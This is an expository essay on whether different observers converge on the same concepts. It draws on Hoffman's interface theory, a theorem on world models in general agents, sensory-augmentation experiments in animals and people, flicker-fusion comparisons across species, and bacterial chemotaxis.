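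In the six-cell world, one observer tracked whether the position was odd or even and the other tracked the position modulo 3. They had no readings in common, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Some critics think this is the usual situation and that minds agree mainly because they are alike. For example, suppose two programs can turn the cells of a six-by-six grid black or white. The first scores points for black cells in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. The second scores points for black cells in the central four-by-four square and white ones around it. If memory is limited, the first will probably learn the concept "top half" and the second "central square", even though they have the same senses and see the same grid. Different cameras or memories could make their concepts differ even more. If two minds have the same senses, limits and goals, then their agreement is only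 weak evidence about the world.

The argument is a good reason to discount agreement among people. Wentworth and Lorell cite how quickly babies learn words as evidence for convergence, but all babies have human brains. Chan and colleagues accept that similarities between human minds are only weak evidence about minds in general.

Defenders of the hypothesis have two good replies. First, if both programs play on one grid, each has to predict what the other will do, so each gains a use for both concepts. Second, a capable mind doesn't need to have every concept in advance. Someone who has never seen snow can learn the concept from a few examples. These replies support the claim that general-purpose minds can learn each other's concepts when they have a reason to, but not the stronger claim that they will use the same concepts without one. Biologists learned what a honeybee's dance means, but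 only after years of studying bees.

### Does evolution favour accurate perception?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman goes further than these critics and doubts that perception resembles the world at all. His interface theory compares perception to a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon helps people open a file, but there is no blue rectangle inside the computer. *Objects of consciousness* describes a lion as "a species-specific adaptive symbol". Something in the world triggers the symbol, but that thing almost surely doesn't resemble a lion.

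Part of the support comes from simulated evolution. *Functional contextual implementation of an evolutionary, entropy-based, and embodied free energy framework* describes a game in which creatures choose between territories using uncertain signals. A "truth" creature works out the most probable state of each territory and compares the payoffs of those states. A "fitness-only" creature compares average payoffs. Suppose the first territory has a 40 per cent chance of being in a state worth 6 and a 30 per cent chance of being in each of two worthless states. The second is certainly worth 3. The truth creature picks the first, because its most probable state is worth 6, and gets 2.4 on average. The fitness-only creature picks the second and gets 3.

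A theorem generalises the result. According to the formula in *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents*, the fitness-only strategy has at least an (n − 3)/(n − 1) chance of winning for a creature with n possible percepts, or at least 80 per cent for 11 percepts and 98 per cent for 101. But the truth creature loses because it ignores every state except the most probable one. A creature that kept all the probabilities and used them to average the payoffs would represent the world more accurately and make the same choices as the fitness-only creature.

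In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues count how many payoff functions preserve the structure of the world, such as the order from less to more. With ten amounts of water and ten possible payoffs, there are 10¹⁰ ways to assign a payoff to each amount. Only 92,378 of these, about one in 108,000, have a payoff that never falls as the amount rises. They conclude that if perception tracks payoffs, it almost certainly doesn't show the world's real order.

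This count treats all payoff functions as equally likely. Prakash and colleagues say that anyone who prefers another weighting must explain why natural selection would favour it, and they doubt that anyone can. Chemistry provides at least part of an explanation. Under most of the 10¹⁰ functions, payoffs jump up and down from one amount to the next, whereas a slightly larger drink usually affects a body in almost the same way as a slightly smaller one. But even smooth payoffs can fail to preserve the order of the amounts, because too much water can be as bad as too little.

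In reply, Marlene Berke and her colleagues simulated creatures whose goals change while their perceptual systems stay the same, and found that changing goals favour accurate perception. A small calculation shows why. A creature chooses between two pools, each equally likely to hold 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units of water. For drinking, those amounts are worth 0, 3, 6, 6, 3 and 0, because deep pools are dangerous. For fishing, they are worth 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

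| Amounts the sensor groups together | Average payoff, drinking | Average payoff, fishing | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 5}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} | 4.33 | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} | 4.00 | 3.39 | 3.69 |
| None | 4.33 | 3.47 | 3.90 |

The first sensor groups amounts by their value for drinking. It works as well for drinking as a sensor with twice as many percepts, but it is useless for fishing. The second sensor preserves the order of the amounts and does better overall unless the creature drinks on more than eight days in eleven.

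Hoffman's argument is therefore strongest for creatures with few and fixed needs, such as the tick. Creatures with many needs have more reason to track the amount itself. Since one amount can serve many goals, two species with quite different goals might both track it. Supporters of the interface theory accept that payoffs vary with a creature's state and possible actions, as *Interfacing consciousness* states. They take this as further reason to think that perception won't match the world. But if a creature's perceptual system is fixed, the same variation can favour accuracy.

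### What general agents must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result, that an agent must have an internal model of the world if it succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

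They assume a world with a finite number of states, which the agent observes completely. Its actions change the state with fixed probabilities. A goal can have up to n steps, and for every such goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then someone who knows only how the agent acts for each goal can work out any transition probability P with an error of at most

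√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to offer the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp with an unknown probability. An experimenter can ask the agent to bet on whether 100 presses will light the lamp more than k times, and change k until the agent switches its bet. If it switches when k is near 30, the probability is about 0.3. An agent whose policy didn't contain this information would bet badly.

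For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.105 when goals have up to 51 steps and 0.024 when they have up to 1,001. The agent may know almost nothing about a rare event, since the error at 51 steps can be more than six times P when P is 0.001. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no model, and Richens and colleagues prove that its behaviour may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

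They also tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the experimenters still recovered the probabilities with a small average error. The error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

This strongly supports the claim that flexible agents need to know how their world works. But the theorem covers only the true probabilities, not how an agent stores them or whether it uses them to plan. More importantly for convergence, someone must list the states before the proof begins, and that list already divides up the world.

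The six-cell ring shows this if an agent can either push the object one cell clockwise or hold it still. Suppose the list has two states, odd and even, and all goals refer to them. A perfect agent needs to know only that pushing switches the state and holding preserves it. If the list instead has three states, the position modulo 3, a perfect agent needs to know only that pushing moves the object from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 back to 0. Both agents satisfy the theorem and contain a complete model of their listed states, but they share no variable. An agent with goals of both kinds would have to know about all six cells.

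*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that can't observe the whole state. This removes one unrealistic assumption, but the same problem remains if the theorist still lists the hidden states. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a model's contents and level of detail can vary with the information an agent needs to predict and decide. The theorem is compatible with this because it specifies how well an agent must know the states that its goals mention, but not which states those are.

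## Experiments that change an animal's or a person's senses

Richens and colleagues' theorem applies only after someone has listed the states of the world. An animal's list depends on its senses and on the brain it inherited. Experimenters can change the senses more easily than they can swap the brain. They have raised bats in air in which sound travels faster, given mice a human eye pigment, rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that handles hearing, and strapped compasses to people.

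### Bats in helium

A bat finds its prey by calling and timing the echo. If the echo returns after t seconds and sound travels at c metres per second, the target is ct/2 metres away. In ordinary air c is about 343, so the echo from an insect 1.5 metres away returns after about nine milliseconds. Sound travels faster in air with added helium, so the same insect's echo returns sooner.

Amichai and Yovel (2021), in *Echolocating bats rely on an innate speed-of-sound reference*, used helium to find out whether bats learn the speed of sound. They raised some pups in helium-enriched air from birth and others in ordinary air, then had both groups fly to a target 1.3 metres away in helium. Three explanations of how bats judge distance predict different results:

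| How a bat gets the speed of sound | Raised in ordinary air | Raised in helium |
|---|---|---|
| Learns it as a pup | Lands short | Lands on target |
| Keeps adjusting it throughout life | Lands short, then improves | Lands on target |
| Is born with it | Lands short | Lands short |

Bats judge a target's distance by how long its echo takes to return. Sound travels faster in air mixed with helium, so a bat that assumes the ordinary speed will think the target is closer than it is. If sound travelled 15 per cent faster, for example, the echo from a target 1.3 metres away would take 6.6 milliseconds instead of 7.6, and the bat would place the target at 1.13 metres. Bats raised in helium-enriched air and bats raised in ordinary air both landed in front of the target when tested in the helium mixture, according to Tel Aviv University's *Time Flies and So Do Bats*. Adults that had grown up in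 ordinary air didn't adjust to helium either.

Bats call faster as they approach a target. Both groups called at short intervals during the flight, Massive Science reports, which suggests that they misjudged the distance. Helium-enriched air is also thinner and gives less lift, which might otherwise explain why a bat would drop short.

The pups show that the speed of sound bats rely on is inborn. Those in helium could have learned the faster speed, but they used the same one as the others. The adults' errors alone couldn't show this, because bats might learn the speed early and then be unable to change it. An inborn speed is a little surprising, because the speed of sound varies in nature. Tel Aviv University puts the difference between midsummer and winter at almost 10 per cent, enough to make a bat misjudge a distance of 1.3 metres by 13 centimetres. Amichai and Yovel point out that a flexible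 sense copes better with such changes but takes longer to learn.

They also suggest that bats encode the world in units of time and never convert time to distance. *Time Flies and So Do Bats* (Canadian Friends of Tel Aviv University, 2021) describes a bat as perceiving an insect at nine milliseconds, not at one and a half metres. The errors fit this idea, because a bat that never converts has no estimate of the speed of sound to correct, however often it lands short. But a bat born with a fixed rule for turning milliseconds into metres would make the same errors. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter could make bats match an echo against a distance they know by sight.

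### Mice with a human pigment

Cones are cells in the eye that contain a light-sensitive pigment. A single cone can't separate colour from brightness, because a bright light that its pigment absorbs poorly has the same effect as a dim light that it absorbs well. Ordinary mice have one pigment that responds best to ultraviolet and another, M, that responds best to green. Towards the red end of the spectrum, M does nearly all the work. Suppose that M and a human pigment called L respond to three lights as follows:

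| Light | Response of M | Response of L |
|---|---|---|
| Green, brightness 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Red, brightness 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Red, brightness 5 | 10 | 40 |

An eye with only the M pigment cannot tell the first light from the third. An eye with only the L pigment cannot tell the green light from a red light of brightness 1.125. An eye with both pigments can tell the green light from red light of any brightness.

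In 2007 Gerald Jacobs, Jeremy Nathans and their colleagues reported replacing the mouse gene for the M pigment with the human gene for the L pigment. The gene is on the X chromosome, and each cone in a female uses only one of her two X chromosomes, at random. A female with one mouse gene and one human gene therefore has a mixture of M cones and L cones. Many South American monkeys get three-pigment colour vision in the same way.

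Estrada reported for the University of California, Santa Barbara, that the mice earned a drop of soy milk by picking the odd one out of three lit panels. A mouse that guessed would be right a third of the time. Over tens of thousands of trials, females with both pigments learned to tell apart colours that ordinary mice can't.

Adding a pigment doesn't always give an animal new colour vision. In an earlier line of mice, a human pigment widened the range of light the animals could see, but they didn't gain the colour vision that their receptors seemed to allow. Even in the successful experiment, the mice did less well than a primate would. In Phillips's *New clues to why we see red*, the researcher Neitz attributes part of the difference to primates having more densely packed cones and many more retinal cells that process colour.

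The mice had carried the pigment since before birth, so their brains may have developed differently. Monkeys provide better evidence that an already developed brain can use a new sensor. *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images* describes adult monkeys with two cone pigments that gained a third through gene therapy and could then make color distinctions that require three pigments.

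The same paper warns that better discrimination doesn't prove that an animal has added a new dimension to its colour space. For example, an evenly lit red panel would excite a mouse's L cones more than the M cones scattered among them. The mouse might see the panel as grainy grey and learn to choose it by its graininess, without seeing anything like redness.

### Ferrets that see with the hearing cortex

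If you press gently on a closed eyelid, you see flashes, though no light has reached the eye. Many neuroscientists took such effects to mean that each sensory area of the brain can produce only one kind of sensation, so any activity in the hearing cortex would be experienced as sound. Georgia State University, where one of the researchers later worked, describes the ferret experiments as a test of this idea.

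Mriganka Sur's laboratory operated on ferrets on the first day of life, so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the relay that normally carries sound to the hearing cortex. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur then studied ferrets with this rewiring on only one side of the brain. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the test:

1. The researchers trained each ferret to go left when a light appeared to the normal side of its brain, and right when it heard a sound.
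2. They then showed a light only to the rewired side.
3. A ferret that took the signal for a sound would go right, and one that took it for a light would go left.

The ferrets went left. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes how the team checked which part of the brain was responsible. When the researchers destroyed the usual visual relay on the rewired side, the ferrets still detected the light. When they also destroyed the rewired hearing cortex, the ferrets' detection of light fell sharply, but their detection of sound didn't. Researchers who rewired newborn hamsters likewise found that the new pathways could guide visual behaviour when the normal pathway was missing.

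The ferrets' choices between left and right show that a signal passing through the hearing cortex resembled light more than sound, in whatever way the ferrets had learned to tell the two apart. They don't show what the ferrets experienced. The result is still striking because that patch of cortex normally handles sound.

The cortex also changed. A normal hearing cortex is arranged by pitch, which varies along a single dimension. Roe, Pallas and colleagues, in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, found that the rewired cortex contained a two-dimensional map of the retina, and therefore of visual space. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found groups of cells that preferred lines at particular angles, as in the visual cortex, but arranged less regularly. The new vision was blurrier, so the ferrets could tell fine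 stripes from coarse ones, but not as finely as with the normal pathway. Hearing in the rewired cortex also got worse.

Makin and Krakauer accept that the hearing cortex drove the behaviour, but deny that it took on a new function. They argue that noticing a light requires only signal detection, which the hearing cortex already does, and that no behavioural test showed the ferrets using their new sensitivity to angles. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* endorses a related objection from philosophers that degraded vision isn't the same kind of thing as normal vision.

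These criticisms weaken the claim that one part of the cortex can become any other. However, the test with stripes showed somewhat more than detection, and neither criticism rules out the map. A cortex arranged by pitch developed a spatial map when its signals came from a surface on which neighbouring points receive similar light. This fits Terekhov and O'Regan's argument that an agent can find spatial structure in its signals whichever sensor supplies them.

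### Rats that detect infrared

In 2013 Eric Thomson, Miguel Nicolelis and a colleague tried adding a sense to adult rats. They mounted an infrared detector on each rat's head and connected it to electrodes in the touch cortex, so that the current increased when the rat faced an infrared source. The rats learned to use this signal to find the source, sweeping their heads from side to side as they searched.

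In a later version of the task, rats had to choose among four sources and took about four days to learn. Thomson, Zea and colleagues then sent the infrared signal to the visual cortex instead of the touch cortex (*Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function*, 2017). Rats that had already learned a similar task with visible light typically mastered the infrared one on the first day. Rats without that training learned at about the same rate as those with electrodes in the touch cortex.

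The head start therefore came from earlier learning. A rat that had learned to go to the lit port probably treated the infrared signal as another light and followed the same rule. The rats could also combine infrared and visible light in one task. Infrared gave them information about the room that ordinary rats lack, but they seem to have fitted it into a model they already had, in which signals come from sources at particular places.

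More recent methods change the eye itself. *Recent advances in photothermal nanomaterials for ophthalmic applications* describes an experiment in which researchers attached gold rods and heat-sensitive channels to the remaining cones of blind mice. The cones became sensitive to near-infrared light, and the mice responded to it in behavioural tests. *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* reviews another method, in which injected particles absorb two or more infrared photons and give off one visible photon.

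These particles extend the range of vision but don't add a colour distinction like the one gained by the mice with two pigments. A cone responds to infrared converted into green light just as it does to ordinary green light, so the animal can't tell the two apart by colour. *Multispectral infrared-to-full-color upconversion expanding human vision* reports a device that converts different infrared wavelengths into different visible colours, which would preserve distinctions within the infrared. However, the evidence that it could support vision comes from recordings of light-sensitive cells, not from an animal's choices.

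### A belt that points north

Unlike bats and rats, people can describe a new sense. Peter König and his colleagues in Osnabrück developed the feelSpace belt, which has a compass and a ring of small motors. Only the motor facing north vibrates. In a belt with sixteen motors, the vibration moves to the next motor each time the wearer turns 22.5 degrees.

In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, people trained with the belt for seven weeks in everyday surroundings. Early in the training, their sleep changed in a way consistent with learning a new skill. Brain scans showed activity in sensory areas, higher motor areas and regions involved in navigation. According to *Design of embodied interfaces for engaging spatial cognition*, wearers gradually stopped noticing the vibration but still used it to keep their bearings. *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations*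 reports that some sighted wearers said they felt they would never get lost again.

Such reports are weak evidence that the wearers gained a new way of perceiving space. They knew what the belt was for, and after wearing it for seven weeks they may have expected to have a new sense. People can also become more confident without becoming more skilled. The sleep and scan results don't depend on what the wearers said, but learning an ordinary new skill could produce similar changes.

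Tests of performance are better evidence that people use the signal. In one, an experimenter led a blind wearer along a winding path and asked for the direction back to the start, and the belt improved the answers. But *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt* lists just two blind volunteers, one who lost their sight late and one blind from birth. *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* reports that people who wore a belt signalling virtual north learned the layout of a virtual world better.

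A hand-held compass would give the same information as the belt, but the belt makes north available all the time, so a wearer no longer has to stop and work it out. That could well change which features of a town someone relies on, but the wearers already had the idea of a direction before they put the belt on.

### Colour knowledge in people born blind

People born blind hear all their lives about a sense they lack. John Locke thought they could memorise facts about colour but never understand it. In 2019, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and their colleagues tested what blind people know about how animals look, and in 2021 they tested what blind people know about colour. The table adds an example from other research that *Consensus Paper* summarises.

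| Question | People born blind, compared with sighted people |
|---|---|
| Are elephants larger than cows? | Agree that they are |
| Are bears larger than cows? | Don't share the sighted judgement that they are |
| What colour is a banana? | Less likely to answer "yellow" |
| Are two bananas more likely to match in colour than two cars? | Agree that they are |
| Is red closer to orange than to green? | Many agree that it is |

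The animal study compared 20 people born blind with sighted groups. Blind and sighted participants agreed fairly well about size, shape and texture but disagreed most about colour. Sighted people find colour the easiest feature to put into words, so blind people should have known it best if they learned about appearance by remembering descriptions. Kim and her colleagues concluded that blind people infer much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, for instance that a bat has fur because it is a mammal.

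The blind participants weren't always wrong when they disagreed with the sighted ones. Only sighted participants ranked bears above cows in size, as *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes, but a full-grown dairy cow weighs more than most bears.

In the colour study, blind and sighted participants differed on particular facts but reasoned alike. Both groups expected two bananas to match because a banana's colour comes from its nature, and two stop signs to match because their colour serves a purpose. Both thought two cars could differ. They reasoned the same way about invented objects, which they could not have heard about before. The results are nearly the opposite of what Locke claimed about understanding, since the blind participants were better at explaining colours than at listing them.

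Language also passes on some associations in a weaker form. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also called red heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did. People don't always use what they know, however. *Haptic Compensation* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups.

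The blind participants thus learned much of the structure of colour through language and reasoning, though they would still need a sighted person or a device to tell them the colour of a particular shirt. Richardson argued that a speaker could borrow an alien word without understanding it directly. The blind participants have done more than borrow colour words, because they can predict when colours will match and explain why. But they learned about colour from sighted speakers, as language models do, so their agreement with sighted people doesn't show that a community without sight would ever have thought of colour.

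### Did any of them change what counts as an object or a place?

The experiments most clearly changed which distinctions an observer could make. The mice told apart colours that had looked alike to them, and the rats detected a kind of light that had been invisible to them. The helium experiment also suggests that a sense can determine how an animal encodes a quantity. But as long as the speed of sound stays constant, echo time is proportional to distance, so both give the same order of objects from near to far. Tel Aviv University's *Eyes Wide Shut* reports that bats can find their way over long distances by sound alone. They can therefore keep track of places, whatever units they use.

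None of these experiments shows a change in a basic category such as object or place. The closest to a test of objects comes from people with small magnets implanted in their fingertips. *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* reports that they describe the field around a power transformer as an invisible bubble whose shape they can explore by moving a hand. They seem to perceive the new signal as a new object. But these are adults describing an unfamiliar feeling in ordinary words, so they would probably have talked about objects whatever the magnets did to their perception.

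The animal experiments could hardly have detected such a change, because every task required the animal to treat something as an object in a place. A mouse had to pick a panel, a rat had to go to a port and a bat had to fly to a target. An animal that divided the room differently would have failed, and the experimenter would have recorded it as a poor learner.

The helium pups suggest a further reason for caution. Growing up in helium-enriched air didn't change the speed of sound they assumed. If evolution fixed categories such as "object" as firmly as it fixed that assumption, then changing one animal's senses wouldn't alter them, even if an animal with a different ancestry had quite different categories.

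## Comparisons of animals that live at different speeds and sizes

In an 1860 lecture, the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer argued that every creature measures time by how long it takes to become aware of something its senses register, which he put at between a tenth and a sixth of a second for humans. He expected perception to be quicker in animals with a faster pulse, so a rabbit would experience much more in an hour than an ox. He then imagined people who lived at a different speed from ours, with their pulse, perception and lifespan all changed by the same factor while the rest of nature stayed the same.

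| Pace of life | Lifespan | What seems permanent | What they see moving or changing | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million times faster | 42 minutes | Grass, flowers and even animals | Other people | The cycle of day and night |
| A thousand times faster | 29 days | The season they were born in | A bullet in flight | The moon's return each month |
| A thousand times slower | 80,000 years | Large tree trunks, more or less | Plants growing, the sun crossing the sky in a minute | A mushroom's growth |
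| A million times slower | 80 million years | A bright band across the sky | Snow and leaves coming and going within half a minute | The sun as a ball |

At the fastest of these speeds, light's delay would begin to matter across a room, but von Baer was more interested in the mistakes such people would make. A philosopher among the 42-minute people, born at six on a summer evening, tells his grandchildren that the sun is sinking and the world will probably end within a generation or two. His reasoning is sensible, but his record is too short. Von Baer noted that the 29-day people could read about snow in their ancestors' books. The 42-minute people could infer an animal's movement from its change in position, as we do with the stars. An observer's pace therefore limits what it can perceive directly more than what it can infer.

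If storage is no obstacle, a faster observer's record is more informative than a slower observer's. Von Baer concluded that the slower view is truer, because it reveals that everything except the laws of nature is always changing. But his slowest people can't see the sun, because each of their perceptions takes almost two days, or about 66 lifetimes of his fastest people. The fastest people could reproduce that perception by pooling and averaging their records, but the slowest could never recover a sunset from the average.

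### How fast a light can flicker

Biologists measure the speed of vision with a flashing light. As the flashes get faster, the responses of the light-sensitive cells merge until the light looks steady. The lowest rate at which the light looks steady is the critical flicker fusion frequency, measured in flashes per second, or hertz (Hz).

Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, collected values for 34 species of vertebrate. They ranged from 14 Hz for the European eel to 120 Hz for the golden-mantled ground squirrel. Ten came from behaviour, for example from chickens that earned food by choosing between a flickering window and a steady one. The other 24 came from electrodes that recorded the retina's response to the flashes. The equation that best fitted the data was

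F = 118.6 − 0.0002M + 13.2 log₁₀ q − 41.1D

Here F is the flicker fusion frequency, M is body mass in grams, and q is the resting metabolic rate in watts per gram. D is 1 for species active in dim light and 0 for the rest. The equation gives about 66 Hz for a person, compared with 60 Hz in the data.

Small animals with a fast metabolism tend to have faster vision, as von Baer expected. Healy and colleagues suggest that a large animal gains little from fast vision because its body can't react quickly enough to use it. But the effect of mass is small. Ten extra kilograms lower the frequency by only 2 Hz, so about 200 extra kilograms would match the effect of living in dim light. The estimate also probably depends a lot on a few heavy species, such as the leatherback turtle, which weighs 354 kilograms and has a frequency of 15 Hz.

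Similar animals can differ widely too. The American red squirrel weighs about the same as the golden-mantled ground squirrel and is also active by day, but its value is 60 Hz, half the ground squirrel's. *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* describes a model based on the 2013 data that predicted only 95 to 97 Hz for three species of small songbird, but the birds could tell flickering lamps from steady ones at up to 131, 141 and 146 Hz.

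Later datasets cover more of the animal kingdom. *Potential Biological and Ecological Effects of Flickering Artificial Light* gives values for 81 species, from 6.7 Hz for the cane toad to 400 Hz for the black fire beetle. A later review, *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, lowers the minimum to 0.57 Hz, for a snail. The 400 Hz maximum is doubtful because it comes from the beetle's pit organ, which senses infrared, and the researchers who measured it acknowledged that the figure wasn't accurate.

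The largest comparison so far covers 237 species. *Fast-paced lives demand faster vision* (University of Galway, 2026) reports that flying animals have values about twice as high as those of other animals, and that predators that chase fast prey have higher values than species whose food moves slowly or not at all. It mentions an effect of body size only for aquatic animals, so how an animal moves and feeds may matter more than its weight.

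Comparisons between close relatives are fairer because the animals share most of their anatomy. *Physiological properties of the visual system in the Green Weaver ant* reports 142 to 189 Hz for day-active *Myrmecia* ants and 72 to 125 Hz for nocturnal ones. The fastest of them jumps to catch small flying insects.

People also differ from each other. In *The speed of sight*, Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues (2024) tested 88 people aged 18 to 35 with a flashing light in a dark viewing tube. On the most precise of their three tests, thresholds ranged from 34 to 61 Hz. Of these people, 49 came back for two more sessions, and about 80 per cent of the variation in their results was between individuals. A single figure for a species can therefore leave out large and fairly stable differences. The 60 Hz that Healy and colleagues used for humans is close to the highest value in this group, whose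 average was about 50 Hz.

### Does a faster eye mean slower time?

The data measure how quickly a light can flicker before an eye or an animal stops responding to the flashes, and most of the values in the older datasets come from the retina alone. They don't establish the University of Galway's claim that animals "experience time itself at dramatically different speeds".

Healy and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods, on average, after allowing for mass, metabolism and light, so retinal recordings seem to be a reasonable guide to the flicker an animal can detect. The larger problem is that it is still uncertain whether detecting faster flicker makes a second seem longer.

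Evidence from people suggests that flicker thresholds and the pace of experience are separate. Time can seem to pass faster or slower for the same person depending on mood, attention and task, and *A Mechanism of Synaptic Clock Underlying Subjective Time Perception* describes a recent view that the brain has no single clock for judging time. If flicker thresholds set the pace of experience, one participant in Haarlem and colleagues' study would experience life almost twice as fast as another. That is hard to reconcile with how easily people keep time together in conversation and music.

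The threshold isn't a frame rate either. *Neuropsychological and Neurophysiological Mechanisms behind Flickering Light Stimulus Processing* mentions reports of people telling flickering light from steady light at 500 Hz. The proposed explanation is that rapid eye movements along the edges of an image can spread successive flashes across different parts of the retina.

*Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* reports that mammals' brains operate on almost the same time scales from mouse to whale, although they differ in size by a factor of about 10,000. So even if a large mammal has slow vision, the rest of its brain could work at much the same pace as a mouse's.

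Flicker thresholds are more informative about what an animal can keep track of. Tiger beetles run after their prey, but their vision is too slow to follow it during the chase. According to Healy and colleagues, the beetles have to stop repeatedly to find the prey again. This is good evidence that slow vision limits an animal's information about moving objects, but it doesn't show whether the beetle keeps an estimate of the prey's position between stops or starts over each time.

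### Swimming without inertia

Size also determines which physical laws an animal has to deal with. The physicist Edward Purcell explained this for bacteria in a talk that he published as *Life at low Reynolds number* (1977). The Reynolds number compares a moving object's inertia with the drag from the fluid's viscosity, its resistance to flowing:

Re = (inertial forces) / (viscous forces) = ρvL/η

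Here L is the object's size, v is its speed, and ρ and η are the fluid's density and viscosity. A one-micrometre bacterium swimming through water at 30 micrometres per second has a Reynolds number of about 0.00003. Purcell gave rough values of 100 for a guppy and 10,000 for a human swimmer, but for a 1.8-metre person swimming at one metre per second, the formula gives nearly two million.

A swimmer who pushes off from the wall of a pool glides for several metres. A bacterium that stops swimming coasts for about 0.1 ångström, a tenth of the width of a hydrogen atom, and stops in about 0.6 microseconds, according to *Life at Low Reynolds Number*. A simple calculation shows why. The drag on a small sphere of radius a is 6πηav, so its speed falls by the same proportion in each equal interval of time. The time it takes to fall to 37 per cent of its starting value is

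τ = m / (6πηa) = 2ρa² / (9η)

where m is the sphere's mass and its density is the same as the water's. For a radius of one micrometre, τ is about 0.2 microseconds. After 0.6 microseconds, only about a fifteenth of the speed is left. The total distance is v × τ, or about 0.07 ångström, close to Purcell's figure. Because τ depends on the square of the radius, a sphere ten times as wide would take a hundred times as long to slow down.

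Knowing a rolling ball's velocity helps an observer predict its motion, but a bacterium's own earlier velocity becomes useless to it almost at once, because its speed in still water depends only on how hard its motor is pushing now. Tracking inertia would take up memory without improving any prediction the bacterium could act on. A physics based on a bacterium's experience might take it as a basic law that things move only while something pushes them.

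This is a clearer case than most of two observers having reason to treat different regularities as basic, even though the same laws apply to both. Newton's second law holds for the bacterium, and it explains why the inertia term is too small to matter. The calculation shows that a bacterium has no need to account for inertia, but not whether anything inside the cell represents drag.

### Finding food by comparing now with a few seconds ago

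The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in runs that last about a second. Between runs it tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a new direction. It finds food by making its runs longer when conditions are improving.

A cell could detect a gradient by comparing concentrations at its two ends (spatial sensing) or at different times as it moves (temporal sensing). *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* credits Howard Berg and his colleagues, among others, with showing that *E. coli* uses temporal sensing. The bacterium compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds earlier. In 1986, Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg measured the interval more precisely and found that a cell compares roughly the last second with the three seconds before it.

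Temporal sensing, which compares concentrations at different times, suits a small, fast swimmer. Suppose the concentration of a food chemical rises by 10 per cent per millimetre. The difference between the ends of a body two micrometres long is 0.02 per cent. Between the start and end of a one-second run at 30 micrometres per second, it is 0.3 per cent, fifteen times as much. The relative random error in counting N molecules is about 1/√N, so detecting a difference fifteen times as large takes about 1/225 as many molecules.

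A much longer memory wouldn't help the bacterium, because it is so small that collisions with water molecules keep turning it as it swims. These collisions can put it off course by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds, according to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*. A concentration from ten seconds ago is therefore little help in judging whether the present direction is a good one.

The memory is chemical, as *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* explains:

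1. Food molecules bind to receptors on the cell and reduce the activity of an enzyme, CheA.
2. CheA then activates less of a protein, CheY, that makes the cell tumble, so the run continues.
3. Two other enzymes slowly add or remove small chemical tags, called methyl groups, on the receptors until CheA returns to its usual activity.

The tags reflect the concentration of food a few seconds ago, while the bound molecules reflect the present concentration. The difference between the two determines how soon the cell tumbles.

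*Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* (Jiang, Ouyang and Tu, 2010) presents a model in which an *E. coli* cell responds to the gradient of the logarithm of a chemical's concentration, so a rise from 100 to 101 units has the same effect as one from 10,000 to 10,100. This matches the behaviour of real bacteria. According to *Twists and turns*, most tested species can detect very small percentage changes across background concentrations that vary at least 100,000-fold.

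Such a cell can find food without representing where the food is. If someone slowly added the chemical everywhere in a well-stirred dish, the cell would get the same signal as when it swam towards a source. It can't tell a change of position from a change of state, and Poincaré based the idea of space on that distinction. *E. coli* depends on nearby places having similar concentrations, but nothing in this mechanism represents a place. This counts against the suggestion that any creature that has to find food will probably represent nearness.

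White blood cells called neutrophils also follow chemical gradients to infections. They are roughly ten micrometres across and crawl only about ten micrometres per minute. In a few seconds, a neutrophil moves less than a tenth of its own width, so it has more to gain from comparing concentrations at its two ends than from tracking how they change over time. *A computational model for how cells choose temporal or spatial sensing* treats the two methods as distinct strategies for the same task.

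### Within reach, but perhaps not represented

Comparisons are most reliable when they rule something out. Fluorescent lamps on a 50 Hz supply flicker 100 times a second, which most people see as steady light. About one in seven of the 81 species in the flicker dataset could follow flicker faster than 100 Hz. In bright enough light, those species could detect the lamp's flicker and might learn to use it. A toad whose eyes stop following flicker at 6.7 Hz can't learn about it by looking, unless something slows the signal down.

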